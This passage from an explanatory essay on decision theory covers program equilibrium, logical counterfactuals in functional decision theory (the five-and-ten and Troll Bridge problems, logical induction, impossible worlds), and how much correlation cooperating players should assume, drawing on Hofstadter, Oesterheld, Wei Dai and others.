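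When programs required a probability of at least 0.8 and received signals about each other's behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared at 0.48. Programs that required a probability of only 0.5 could cooperate fully at 0.14, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The figures depend on the eight programs and on how one measures transparency, but they suggest that cooperation doesn't always need complete access to the code.

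### Many stable pairs

Access to code makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out defection. Two DefectBots are still a program equilibrium, because a player who switches to another program can't make her opponent's DefectBot cooperate. More generally, every Nash equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium if the players can submit programs that ignore their opponents.

Duclaux and colleagues listed the equilibria among their eight programs under full transparency, allowing players to choose programs at random. Each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator lost 1. They found 21 "extreme" equilibria, which fall into three separate groups and from which one can construct all the others. Players always cooperate in one group and always defect in another. In the third, which contains a single symmetric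 equilibrium, both cooperate with probability 11/18 and each gets 1.5 on average.

In a simulated population where successful programs became more common, every random starting mix tested ended in full cooperation. The outcomes of two match-ups depended on the open problem about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption about that problem, 95.9% of the starting mixes still ended in full cooperation. This is encouraging, but it describes which programs would spread over many games. Two designers who submit programs only once still need a way to choose among the stable pairs.

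### Rules written by hand

A designer who follows CDT can accept all of this. If she expects Bob to submit FairBot, she can submit FairBot too, because his program will read hers, so her choice causes it to cooperate. She is like the programmer in Soares and Fallenstein's example who writes the code before anyone copies it. Program equilibrium can therefore explain why designers benefit from building cooperative programs, but it doesn't show that CDT is wrong.

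Critch thinks CDT has a problem once the programs are running. Suppose two FairBots are on separate computers and will print their answers at the same moment. What one prints has no effect on what the other prints, so the dominance argument seems to support printing "defect". But FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it is impossible for one to gain by defecting while the other cooperates. This is much like Soares's reply about twins, except that the impossibility follows from FairBot's code rather than from a judgement about whether two agents are similar. A causal theorist can still answer that the designer made the useful choice and that FairBot itself has nothing left to decide.

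There is some truth in this answer, because FairBot's code never mentions payoffs. It would act the same way if mutual cooperation were a disaster for both players. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that program equilibrium leaves the reasoning to the designers and doesn't address how the agent itself should reason or learn. They would like a system that could work out for itself that a program like Oesterheld's was worth using.

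Critch and colleagues describe a program that comes a little closer to this. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". No opponent can exploit it, and it cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot when the limits on proof length are high enough. But someone still chose that condition by hand. A program that maximised utility would have to work out the consequences of each available act, including the acts it will not take, and it might find misleading proofs about those.

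## Why there is no agreed rule for supposing a different output

An agent who maximises expected utility has to compare the act she will take with acts she won't take. For an LDT agent, this means supposing that her decision function returns something it doesn't return. A deterministic function has exactly one output for each input, so if hers returns "cooperate" given her beliefs, goals and observations, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336. The sentence "if my function had returned 'defect', my twin would have defected" is therefore a counterlogical, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible. Philosophers also use the wider term "counterpossible", which covers any kind of impossibility.

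### The missing graph

The FDT equation takes the graph G as an input, so an FDT agent doesn't have to work out counterlogicals. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote a version without G. It uses an operator called *true*, which would adjust the agent's probabilities to fit a scenario in which any given logical statement holds. One could then ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. But they didn't know how to define this operator, so they used the graph instead. Once a graph specifies how changing one logical fact would affect everything else, the agent can apply Pearl's *do* operator to it.

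It is hard to say where the graph's arrows should go, even in simple arithmetic. Suppose that 6,288 + 1,048 had been 3,159. A calculator working out that sum would presumably show 3,159. It is less clear whether 6,288 + 1,049 would then be 3,160 or still 7,337, or whether 3,159 − 1,048 would be 6,288 or still 2,111. Changing everything that follows logically from the supposition leads to a contradiction, and changing nothing else leaves the calculator still showing 7,336, so a useful graph has to change some of the consequences but not all of them.

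Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. An experimenter can flip a switch and see whether a light comes on, but nobody can change what a fixed function returns and see what else changes. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out the structure of subjunctive dependence "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework is suitable for it. They also regard the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Levinstein and Soares likewise say that FDT needs a more developed theory of counterpossibles to succeed, in the 2020 journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (quoted in Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*).

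Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either the claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how someone's prediction would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output. People already do this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

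The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false doesn't know whether it is. If she derives a contradiction, she has proved the conjecture and can stop. An FDT agent may be almost certain that she will cooperate, but she still has to suppose that she defects and keep reasoning sensibly from there. The point about narrow questions is stronger. In the twin case, most people who accept subjunctive dependence would draw the same arrows, but they can't rely on this shared judgement when the other player is a near-copy.

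### Standard semantics and impossible worlds

Philosophers have a well-developed theory of ordinary counterfactuals, mostly due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this theory, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds and so no counterexamples, and the conditional counts as true whatever B is. For an agent whose function returns "cooperate", all of these are then true:

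- If my function returned "defect", I would get $1,000.
- If my function returned "defect", I would get $1,001,000.
- If my function returned "defect", I would get nothing.

She can't rank defecting against cooperating on this basis, because she has no reason to use one figure rather than another.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends this consequence. His *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the example of two sentences about whales. One is that if whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it is, and the other is that it would be just as it is. Whales are mammals by nature, so presumably they couldn't have been fish, and on the standard theory both sentences are true, although they seem to conflict. His *Counterpossibles* argues that when such conditionals look false, we are relying on a fallible heuristic. "If A, then B" and "if A, then not B" do conflict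 whenever A is possible, so we may treat them as conflicting out of habit even when A is impossible.

If Williamson is right, an LDT agent can't get her figures from ordinary counterfactuals, even if it seems obvious that her twin would have defected if she had. She could still use some other kind of supposition, but someone would have to specify it.

Other philosophers, including Daniel Nolan in 1997, have extended the standard theory with impossible worlds, in which contradictions or false mathematical claims can hold. A counterlogical can then be false, because B may be false in the closest impossible worlds where A is true. This gives LDT agents the kind of conditional they need, if someone can say which impossible worlds are closest.

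For exact copies, a fairly natural choice is the impossible world in which the shared function returns "defect" in both rooms, so both players defect. An impossible world in which it returns "defect" in the agent's room and "cooperate" in her twin's seems stranger, because one function then has two different outputs on the same input.

An agent and her near-copy compute slightly different functions. If both functions actually return "cooperate", a world in which only hers returns "defect" changes one mathematical fact, and a world in which both return "defect" changes two. Ranking worlds by how few facts they change therefore makes the players' choices independent. Ranking them by how well they preserve the general resemblance between the players implies that he would defect if she did. Either ranking can be used with impossible worlds, so the agent needs to be given one as an input, just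 as she needed to be given a graph.

### Misleading proofs

Some LDT researchers tried to avoid counterfactuals by designing agents that look for proofs of ordinary logical conditionals, such as "if I cooperate, I get $1,000,000". In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Logicians call a conditional with a false A vacuously true. The researchers hoped this wouldn't matter while an agent was still working out what to do.

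The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the amount it takes. It has access to its own code and the rules of the game. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10.

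Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The program's downfall goes as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for the program to find.
2. The program then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is vacuously true.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true.
5. The program's axioms are strong enough to prove line 4, so by Löb's theorem S does have a proof.

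If the program searches for long enough, it finds a proof of this kind and takes the $5. It hasn't made a logical error, because S is true. But S is true only because the program doesn't take the $10, so S doesn't show what would have happened if it had.

The same thing can happen between copies. Suppose a program plays an exact copy of itself, and it defects if it can prove that defecting pays more and otherwise cooperates. Consider the statement "if I defect, I get $1,000, and if I cooperate, I get nothing". If this has a proof, both copies defect and get $1,000 each, and the half about cooperating is vacuously true. So the statement has a proof, and the copies defect. If a designer swaps the two acts, so that the program cooperates if it can prove that cooperating pays more, the copies cooperate. The outcome depends on the arbitrary choice of which act needs a proof, as it did for FairBot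 and the reversed FairBot.

The usual fix is the chicken rule. Before comparing payoffs, the program searches for a proof that it won't take some act, and if it finds one, it takes that act immediately. Any such proof would then have a false conclusion, so the program can't find one if its axioms are consistent. The rule also blocks the proof of S, because the program can easily prove that if it takes the $10, it gets $10. Together with S, this would prove that it doesn't take the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10.

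The chicken rule causes trouble in the Troll Bridge problem. A program gets 10 points for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for staying where it is, and −10 if a troll destroys the bridge while it is crossing. The troll does this only if the program's axioms are inconsistent. Hardly anyone expects them to be, so crossing looks safe. But suppose the program had a proof that crossing would score −10. It would then cross only if its axioms were inconsistent, for instance because they also proved that it wouldn't cross, which would trigger the chicken rule. The troll would then destroy the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing would score −10, crossing would indeed score −10, and by Löb's theorem, as before, such a proof exists.

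The program never crosses. It treats its own crossing as a sign that arithmetic is inconsistent, much as an EDT agent treats smoking as a sign of the lesion. An agent that could suppose it crossed while holding arithmetic fixed would avoid this problem, but we would still need a rule for making that supposition.

### Probabilities for logical facts

An agent could use probabilities instead of proofs. Standard probability theory is unsuitable as it stands because it requires the agent to assign probability 1 to every logical truth, including those nobody has worked out. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant, Taylor, Soares, Critch and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published in 2016, drops this requirement. It works like a betting market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be a theorem, and its price is the statement's probability. The algorithm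 sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

Prices in this market become sensible before anyone finds the proofs. If nobody has had time to calculate some distant digit of pi, the price of "this digit is 7" should settle near 10 cents. Likewise, an agent who hasn't finished deciding could assign sensible probabilities to her own output and to that of a player who reasons similarly.

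But she also needs probabilities conditional on acts she won't take. The usual formula for the probability of B given A divides the probability of "A and B" by the probability of A, so it is undefined when A has probability 0. Yudkowsky and Soares considered an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent conditions on her function's output instead of setting it. They didn't adopt it in their paper because they knew of no formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical statements.

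A logical inductor gives a false statement a small positive probability until it finds a disproof, and so avoids dividing by 0. But the conditional probability is then a ratio of two tiny numbers, which can be almost anything. In the inductor's market, a bet that the twin will cooperate if the agent does is refunded whenever the agent defects. If she defects every time, traders never lose money by betting wrongly. She may start out thinking that cooperating would be disastrous, defect for that reason, and never find out that she was mistaken.

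A common remedy is to make the agent try each act occasionally. Suppose that two copies of an agent normally defect, but each has a 1% chance of cooperating at random. If they use separate random numbers, the other copy cooperates 1% of the time whatever the agent does, so C is 0 and they learn to defect. If they share the same random numbers, each cooperates exactly when the other does, so C is 1 and they learn to cooperate. The copies deliberate in the same way in both cases, so the difference in their random numbers shouldn't matter to an LDT agent. The agent has learned what happens when a random number overrides her decision, not what would happen if her deliberation ended differently. Some LDT theorists are nevertheless willing to rely on ordinary conditional probability.

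### Supposing that the agent uses a different function

Kocurek accepts CDT but grants, for the sake of argument, that FDT gives the right verdicts in the standard cases. Kocurek then argues that FDT needs counterpossibles only on one reading of "my decision function". The number of players in a football team could have been ten, even though eleven could not have been ten, because "the number of players in a football team" is a description that could have fitted a different number. "The function I use" can be a description of the same sort. On this *de dicto* reading, "the function I use returns 'defect'" is an ordinary possibility, because the agent might have used another function. On the *de re* reading, the agent supposes that the very function she actually uses returns something else, which is impossible.

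Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* reading suits most people, since few of us know what function we compute. Counterpossibles matter only to an agent who is certain that she would still be using the same function if its output were different. A person might become this certain after years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or by becoming thoroughly convinced of a decision theory. The assumption is more natural for an AI system that can read its own source code, and the founders of FDT had artificial agents in mind.

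According to Kocurek, the *de dicto* reading arguably still yields the usual FDT verdicts about Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, but the twin case is harder. If the agent had used a different function, her twin might still have used the original, and they would no longer have been twins. Yudkowsky and Soares had already found a similar difficulty in Newcomb's problem for a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if she used another function. The agent would have to suppose that anyone predicting her real function made the predictions appropriate to the replacement. That requires knowing how the predictors would respond if her real function behaved differently, which is the original problem of how to suppose a different output.

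For agents who do know their own functions, Kocurek addresses Schwarz's worry that supposing an impossibility could violate the laws of probability. If an agent supposes "A and not A", it seems that A and its negation should each get probability 1, but their probabilities are supposed to add up to 1. Kocurek responds by distinguishing the agent's word "not" from the theorist's. Intuitionists, for example, don't accept "A or not A" for every A. A theorist can still describe an intuitionist's beliefs with ordinary probabilities, as long as she doesn't assume that the intuitionist's "not" means the same as hers.

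Kocurek extends this idea to explain how anyone could know that a counterpossible is true. To suppose something impossible is to reinterpret the words so that they describe a possibility. For example, "if whales were fish" might lead us to use "fish" for any large animal that swims in the sea. Whales would then count as fish and behave exactly as they do now. An agent assesses a counterlogical by checking whether the "then" part is true under reasonable reinterpretations that make the "if" part true.

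This seems a plausible account of how people reason about impossibilities, and it avoids impossible worlds. But an agent facing a near-copy could reinterpret "my function returns 'defect'" in a way that also changes what the near-copy's function returns, or in a way that doesn't. Kocurek says that what counts as reasonable depends on context, and accepts that the problem of counterpossibles "lingers" for this reason.

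Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could learn which graphs or rankings of worlds give good results across a range of typical problems. This might work with plenty of feedback. But designers would have to choose the problems, and a system trained mostly against its own copies would probably learn different arrows for its graph than one trained mostly against strangers.

### Graphs with variables for decision rules

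The mechanised causal graphs that MacDermott and colleagues used for the twin case offer a more formal way to suppose that an agent decides differently. Besides ordinary variables, such as each player's act, these graphs have variables for the rules that determine them, so one can change an agent's decision rule without supposing anything contradictory. If two agents have identical source code, then on the logical reading this change applies to both of their rules. If the code differs, the notation makes explicit whether changing what one agent's code compiles to also changes what the other's compiles to, but someone still has to decide whether it does.

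In *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, Bunthut (2020) tried to build the missing graph directly. Its variables are propositions and its arrows follow inferences, so changing one proposition changes those that depend on it. Bunthut admits that the scheme isn't workable in its present form. Any such scheme has to deal with inferences often running both ways. One can infer 7,336 − 1,048 = 6,288 from 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336, or the other way round, whereas a switch turns on a light but the light doesn't flip the switch.

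*Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* proposes avoiding counterlogicals but leaves open which structures in the world count as implementing a given function. The paper notes that FDT already has this problem, because an FDT agent also has to find where the world computes her function before she can work out what setting its output would do.

### The argument that FDT is ill-defined

Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, thinks these attempts are looking for something that doesn't exist. The title of *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (2026) alludes to the fable in which some mice agree that a bell on the cat would keep them safe, but none of them can put it there. The argument is about the FDT equation that uses G. It doesn't cover TDT, UDT or an evidential version of LDT. In outline, it runs as follows:

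1. Take a consistent mathematical theory, such as PA, that can express claims about what programs return. If a program halts with a certain output, the theory proves that it does.
2. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes something false about a program's behaviour, for example that it returns one output when it actually returns another.
3. FDT needs such counterfactuals, because an FDT agent compares different outputs of the same function.
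4. There are no such counterfactuals, because the question of what would follow isn't well posed.
5. FDT is therefore ill-defined, and nobody can adequately formalise it.

The mathematical assumptions in line 1 lend some support to line 4. If the agent's program returns "cooperate", the theory proves that it does and that it doesn't return "defect". Supposing that it does return "defect" therefore produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows, including both "my twin defects" and "my twin cooperates". To get a useful answer, one would have to give up part of the theory, and the theory doesn't specify which part.

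jessicata also defends a weaker claim, that the problem is difficult, impossible or ill-posed, and that it is philosophical as well as technical. Yudkowsky and Soares already concede much of this, since they doubt whether Pearl's framework can handle the missing graph.

Wei Dai briefly criticised logical counterfactuals in 2019, and jessicata did so at more length in 2020. Jessicata described a robot that learns its own source code, takes one action and later wonders whether it could have taken another. Jessicata argued that a world where it took the other action is incoherent, because the same code would have to return a different output, and that reasoning about such a world far enough leads to a contradiction.

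Taylor offered two alternatives. The first was to deny that there are any facts about what would have happened. An agent would then rely on ordinary logical conditionals while she was still unsure what she would do, which exposes her to misleading proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem. Taylor preferred the second, in which the robot supposes that if it had acted differently, it would have found different source code. This is at least consistent, because its programmers could have written different code.

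One reader objected by describing a robot that has learned from long experience that turning left pays $10 and turning right pays $5. Worlds in which its code makes it turn right anyway may differ from ours in other ways. If turning right usually pays $100 in those worlds, the robot will turn right. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to suppose that a program that maximises a certain payoff would choose the path with the lower payoff, but acknowledged that the theory was not yet worked out.

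A defender of FDT can answer the argument from contradiction by denying that a supposition must include all its logical consequences. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, an FDT agent's suppositions are only notes on scratch paper, so they can leave out a great deal. When the agent sets F to "defect", she recalculates the variables that G connects to F and then stops without looking for a contradiction, so she never derives one.

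transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, tells a story that supports this answer, although it doesn't mention Taylor's argument. A robot promises to deliver a pizza by the shortest route and takes an hour. The customer sues, using a simulation of launches through the asteroid belt to show that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot objects that the simulation is unrealistic. A complete simulation would include the robot's own program, which always chooses the long route, so it could never show the pizza taking the short one. The judge accepts the customer's simulation. It can answer the question because it leaves out the part that fixes the robot's choice.

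An FDT agent's graph is also a limited model, since it leaves out the calculation that fixes F. This seems a good reply to the claim that supposing a different output must end in contradiction. Everyone in the story agrees on what the limited simulation should include, because a pizza's flight doesn't depend on why someone launched it. But in a prisoner's dilemma, the parties disagree about whether the other player's choice should change along with F. FDT has no rule to settle this, so Taylor seems right that the equation alone doesn't define a complete theory. It is less certain whether anyone could supply an acceptable rule.

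### Two graphs for the same near-copy

People can disagree about counterfactuals even when they agree about everything that happens. transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *One David Lewis defects on another*, imagines two identical robots that reason as Lewis did and defect against each other. The author would tell one robot that if it had cooperated, the other would have cooperated too. The robot would answer that the other defected and would have done so regardless. The author and the robot accept the same facts about the robots' programs and acts, so the author concludes that resolving their dispute is unlike resolving a disagreement about a fact.

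Even people who accept FDT may be unsure what it implies for near-copies. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) considers 1,000 agents who are alike except that each knows its own serial number. Any agent can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, while volunteers get nothing. loops is unsure how FDT agents who choose single acts would reason here, but believes they would treat each other's decisions as independent, as the cloned guard and inmate did.

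In that game, the uncertainty makes no difference to an agent choosing a single act. If the others are independent of her, volunteering costs her $1 and gains her nothing. If they all do what she does, volunteering means that everyone pays $1 and nobody gets the prize. She should stay out either way. (Agents who choose policies can do better, by picking one that makes a single serial number volunteer.)

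In a prisoner's dilemma, the choice of graph can reverse the advice. Suppose an agent plays a near-copy for the twin payoffs. She thinks each of them is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that they will make the same choice 95% of the time. Here are two graphs that fit these beliefs:

- Shared output: arrows lead from F, the output of her function, to both players' acts. The arrow to his act is unreliable and fails to carry her choice 5% of the time.
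- Shared background: arrows lead from something the players have in common, such as their upbringing or design, to F and to the output of his function. No arrow leads from F to his act.

| | Shared output | Shared background |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the players choose alike | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C when the agent sets F | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value of cooperating | $950,000 | $500,000 |
| Value of defecting | $51,000 | $501,000 |
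| Advice | Cooperate | Defect |

In the shared-background graph, setting F leaves the background unchanged, so the other player's probability of cooperating stays at 0.5. In the shared-output graph, that probability is either 0.05 or 0.95, depending on how she sets F.

Watching the two players for longer wouldn't reveal which graph is right, because both predict the same pattern of choices. If the players were programs, an engineer could force one to print "defect", but that wouldn't reveal it either. The other program's output wouldn't change, which is what both graphs predict, since neither has an arrow from one player's act to the other's. An EDT agent doesn't have to choose between the graphs. She uses only the probabilities, which are the same in both, and cooperates.

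## How much correlation to assign between reasoners who are not copies

An EDT agent doesn't need a graph, but she still has to judge how much more likely she would think the other player is to cooperate if she learned that she herself had cooperated. An LDT agent who conditions on her function's output instead of setting it has to make the same judgment. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such probabilities are easier to get than a causal model. One can record what similar agents observed, what they chose and how they fared when they faced the same decision. Strangers who play once seldom have such records, and people who have thought about such one-off games between strangers disagree widely about C.

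### Superrationality

The highest estimate comes from an argument that all rational players must choose alike. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a game he set twenty friends in 1983. Each was to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that choice would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, while a lone defector would get $95. Hofstadter told his friends to maximize their own winnings and not to consult anyone.

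Hofstadter hoped the players would all cooperate. If reasoning alone settles what to do, he argued, it settles it the same way for everyone, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. A player should therefore expect the others to give the same letter she gives, and she would rather have the $57 she gets if everyone cooperates than the $19 she gets if everyone defects. Her choice doesn't alter theirs. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 doesn't imagine that the other children's answers change too, but she does change her mind about what they wrote. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and take into account that the others do too, and between such players C is 1.

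Fourteen of the twenty defected and got $43 each. The six cooperators got $15 each. None of those whose reasons Hofstadter reports had followed his argument. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh came closer to superrationality, although he defected. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that, with that many cooperators, defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating.

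Buresh's forecast was right. He had used his own mind as evidence about the others, but he didn't treat his final choice as evidence. The poll can't show whether he should have, but it does show that twenty bright people can think hard about the same letter and reach different answers, which counts against assigning a C of 1 to people like them. Hofstadter thought most of his friends had missed the critical step, and wished he had stressed in the letter that all the players were rational. But someone who receives such a letter has to predict what the others will do, including those who miss that step.

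With these payoffs, cooperating was also better only if the correlation was strong. Suppose that if a player defected, each of the others would cooperate with probability 0.3, roughly the proportion who did cooperate. Cooperating would then have a higher expected payoff only if it raised that probability above 0.73.

Similar players can also have the same doubts. Hofstadter discusses a game in which each of twenty people may press a button for a certain $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who is inclined to hold back but wavers slightly may realise that the others are probably wavering too, which gives her more reason to press, and so on. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". If she thinks each of the others will hold back with probability 0.95, holding back is worth about $377 to her. At 0.88 it is worth about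 $88, so she should press.

### Correlation beyond close copies

Oesterheld's 2017 paper *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* relies on a weaker claim than Hofstadter's. Its main example is a donation game with twenty participants, each of whom can either add $2 to every other participant's payoff or add $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. If each of the other nineteen is more likely to cooperate by a probability of C when a participant cooperates than when she defects, cooperating gains her an expected $38 × C and costs her $5, so it pays when C is above about 0.13.

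Oesterheld begins with near-copies. One copy might have forgotten a childhood memory, be better at basketball, or receive the letter in a different font. The correlation weakens as such differences accumulate, but he expects it to stay strong as long as they don't affect the participants' reasoning. He also doubts the objection that only near-copies are correlated, partly because agents with different goals and different ways of assigning probabilities can still follow EDT. He doesn't claim to have proved the objection wrong, because there is no agreed theory of how to assign such correlations.

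He doesn't claim the correlations are usually large. If he received Hofstadter's letter, he wouldn't regard his decision as nearly determining everyone else's, and he thinks the conditions for superrationality seldom hold on Earth. His argument for acting on superrationality depends on how many agents a very large universe would contain. Suppose 99.99% of them are uncorrelated with us, and the remaining 0.01% number a billion. If our cooperating makes each of that billion one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect ten million more cooperators.

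The correlation also depends on an agent's reasons. If she acts only because of a certain consideration, her act is no evidence of what people who don't know or care about that consideration will do. Someone who cooperates on superrational grounds with nineteen people who make fun of superrationality shouldn't expect them to cooperate too. A participant called Dennis also can't exploit the others by following the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He adopts it because he wants everyone but himself to cooperate. A participant called Dana who reasons similarly will make an exception for Dana, so Dennis's adopting the rule is evidence that others will defect too.

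C could in principle be negative, in which case cooperating would be evidence that others will defect. Oesterheld thinks this is rarely plausible. If we believed that 0.1% of the agents who have considered superrationality cooperate, and then learned that a randomly chosen one does, we would normally raise our estimate slightly. Some agents may reason as we do and then do the opposite, but he doesn't expect evolution to produce many of them. An agent who deliberately became one would have to find out what the others were doing and then cooperate whenever they defected.

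There is also a mathematical limit on how negatively correlated the choices in a group can be. If Alice always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob always does the opposite of Carol, then Alice and Carol always act alike. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the variance of the total number of cooperators is the sum of the individual variances, each at most 1/4, plus the covariances for all ordered pairs of different agents. A variance can't be negative, so the average covariance among n agents can't be below −1/(4(n − 1)). For twenty agents, this is about −0.013, whereas the average can be as high as 0.25.

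This is a good reason not to expect negative correlations to dominate in a large group. But it applies only to the average, so one contrarian among nineteen conformists could still be negatively correlated with all of them. Oesterheld accepts that the argument assumes we aren't special in this way, and that its strength depends on how we spread our uncertainty over the possible correlations.

### Agents who share little besides a theory

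Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, was less optimistic. Dai pointed out that two agents who adopt the same "obvious" decision theory may still choose differently because their heuristics, intuitions, prior beliefs or goals differ.

Dai also described a case in which beliefs about correlation are self-fulfilling. Alice, Bob and Carol are identical except in these beliefs. Alice and Bob are sure they will choose alike, and all three are sure Carol's choice is independent of the other two. Two of them, picked at random, play for the twin payoffs without knowing whom they face. If Alice cooperates, she gets $1,000,000 against Bob and nothing against Carol, or $500,000 on average. If she defects, she gets $1,000 against either. She therefore cooperates, and so does Bob. Carol expects both to cooperate, so she defects and gets $1,001,000.

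Everyone's beliefs fit the outcome. Dai didn't know where such beliefs would come from, but suggested that the agents might start with different intuitions about how correlated they are. Those intuitions would lead them to calculate differently, which would make them as uncorrelated as they had supposed.

A defender of TDT replied that agents who are all about to defect have a strong incentive to make their choices depend on each other. The defender added that people who say "obviously, everyone defects" are already assuming a high correlation. Dai answered that if everyone always defects, there is no correlation, just as smoking and cancer aren't correlated in a world where nobody smokes and nobody gets cancer.

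The two sides seem to mean different things by "correlation". Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents kept making the same decision, their choices would be uncorrelated in the record. He means correlation in the beliefs of someone who doesn't yet know what the agents will do. Dai is right about the record, but an agent who is still deliberating needs Oesterheld's kind of correlation. If similar agents have always defected, that is some evidence that they respond to the same arguments, but it doesn't establish that if one had reached a different conclusion, the others would have too.

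Dai also doubted that agents could easily create the correlation they need. To make its move depend on another player's, an agent has to know something about how the other player decides, and the other player has to know that the agent has done this. Dai thought this was a weaker route to cooperation than proving what one's source code is. Carol also wouldn't want to be correlated with the others, since she profits from their cooperation.

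Human deliberation may also be too sensitive to small details for strangers' choices to be strongly correlated. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that only a simulation of someone's thoughts could predict their choice in Newcomb's problem almost perfectly. Even then, Neal expects some people to often choose differently from their own simulations, because their decisions could depend on the details of a memory or the timing of a reaction. If so, two strangers could choose differently much more easily. Neal follows CDT and would defect in a prisoner's dilemma regardless of correlation, but someone who follows EDT can also accept that decisions are this sensitive. Some people who accept updateless versions of EDT likewise expect the dependence that FDT relies on to matter little in practice, because it seems so brittle.

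### Evidence that screens off the correlation

C also depends on what the agent already knows. A fact screens off a correlation if, once she knows it, her own act gives her no further evidence about the other player's act. For example, in a version of Newcomb's problem where box B is transparent, she can see whether it is full, so her choice is no longer evidence about its contents.

An agent's own motives can have a similar effect. Defenders of EDT rely on this when they say that an agent who has noticed her urge to smoke can smoke. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), philosophers call a noticeable sign like this a "tickle", and Ellery Eells held that a "metatickle" is available even when a tickle isn't.

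The same effect can undermine cooperation between people who are alike because they share a background. Suppose two players grew up in the same town, and their upbringing left them both leaning towards cooperating or both leaning towards defecting, with equal probability. Each player then follows this leaning 80% of the time, independently of the other. The table shows how the first player's C falls as she learns what the leaning is.

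| Her confidence that they lean towards cooperating | Probability he cooperates if she does | Probability he cooperates if she defects | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the first row, she has no idea which way they lean, so her own choice is good evidence about it. In the last row, she already knows which way they lean, so her choice gives her no further evidence. If all twenty participants in the donation game shared such a leaning, she would cooperate in the first row, where C is above 0.13, and defect in the other two. Learning that they lean towards cooperating makes her more confident that the others will cooperate, but it also removes her reason to cooperate.

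The example assumes that the players depart from their leaning independently. If they depart because they both find the same argument persuasive, some correlation will remain even after they know the leaning. The philosopher Simon Huttegger has also questioned whether Eells and Richard Jeffrey, who offered a related defence, explained how an agent comes to know her own beliefs and desires fully. Someone with only partial self-knowledge would be in the middle row.

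Newcomb's problem usually excludes this effect by stipulation. Neal's condition is that, given the agent's choice, nothing she knows may change how likely she thinks the prediction is to be right. This includes private facts, such as that she hated her decision theory course or first felt inclined to take one box. Nothing guarantees that real players in a prisoner's dilemma meet this condition, so one can't assume that a C of 0.98 in Newcomb's problem has a counterpart among them.

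Watching other people play also lowers C. Suppose a participant in the donation game starts out believing that every possible proportion of cooperators is equally likely, and treats her own choice as one more sample from the same population. Before she has seen anyone play, each of the others has a 2/3 chance of cooperating if she does and a 1/3 chance if she doesn't, so C is 1/3. After she has seen n other people play, C is 1/(n + 3), whatever they chose. After five people it is 1/8, just too low for cooperation to be the better choice, and after a hundred it is about 0.01.

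In Hofstadter's game, even a C of 1/3 would have been too low to favor cooperation. A player who started with the same beliefs would expect $38 from cooperating and about $44 from defecting. These calculations assume that her own choice is no more informative about the other players than a stranger's. If she had reason to think the others were unusually similar to her, she should give her own choice more weight.

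### Judging from before one's observations

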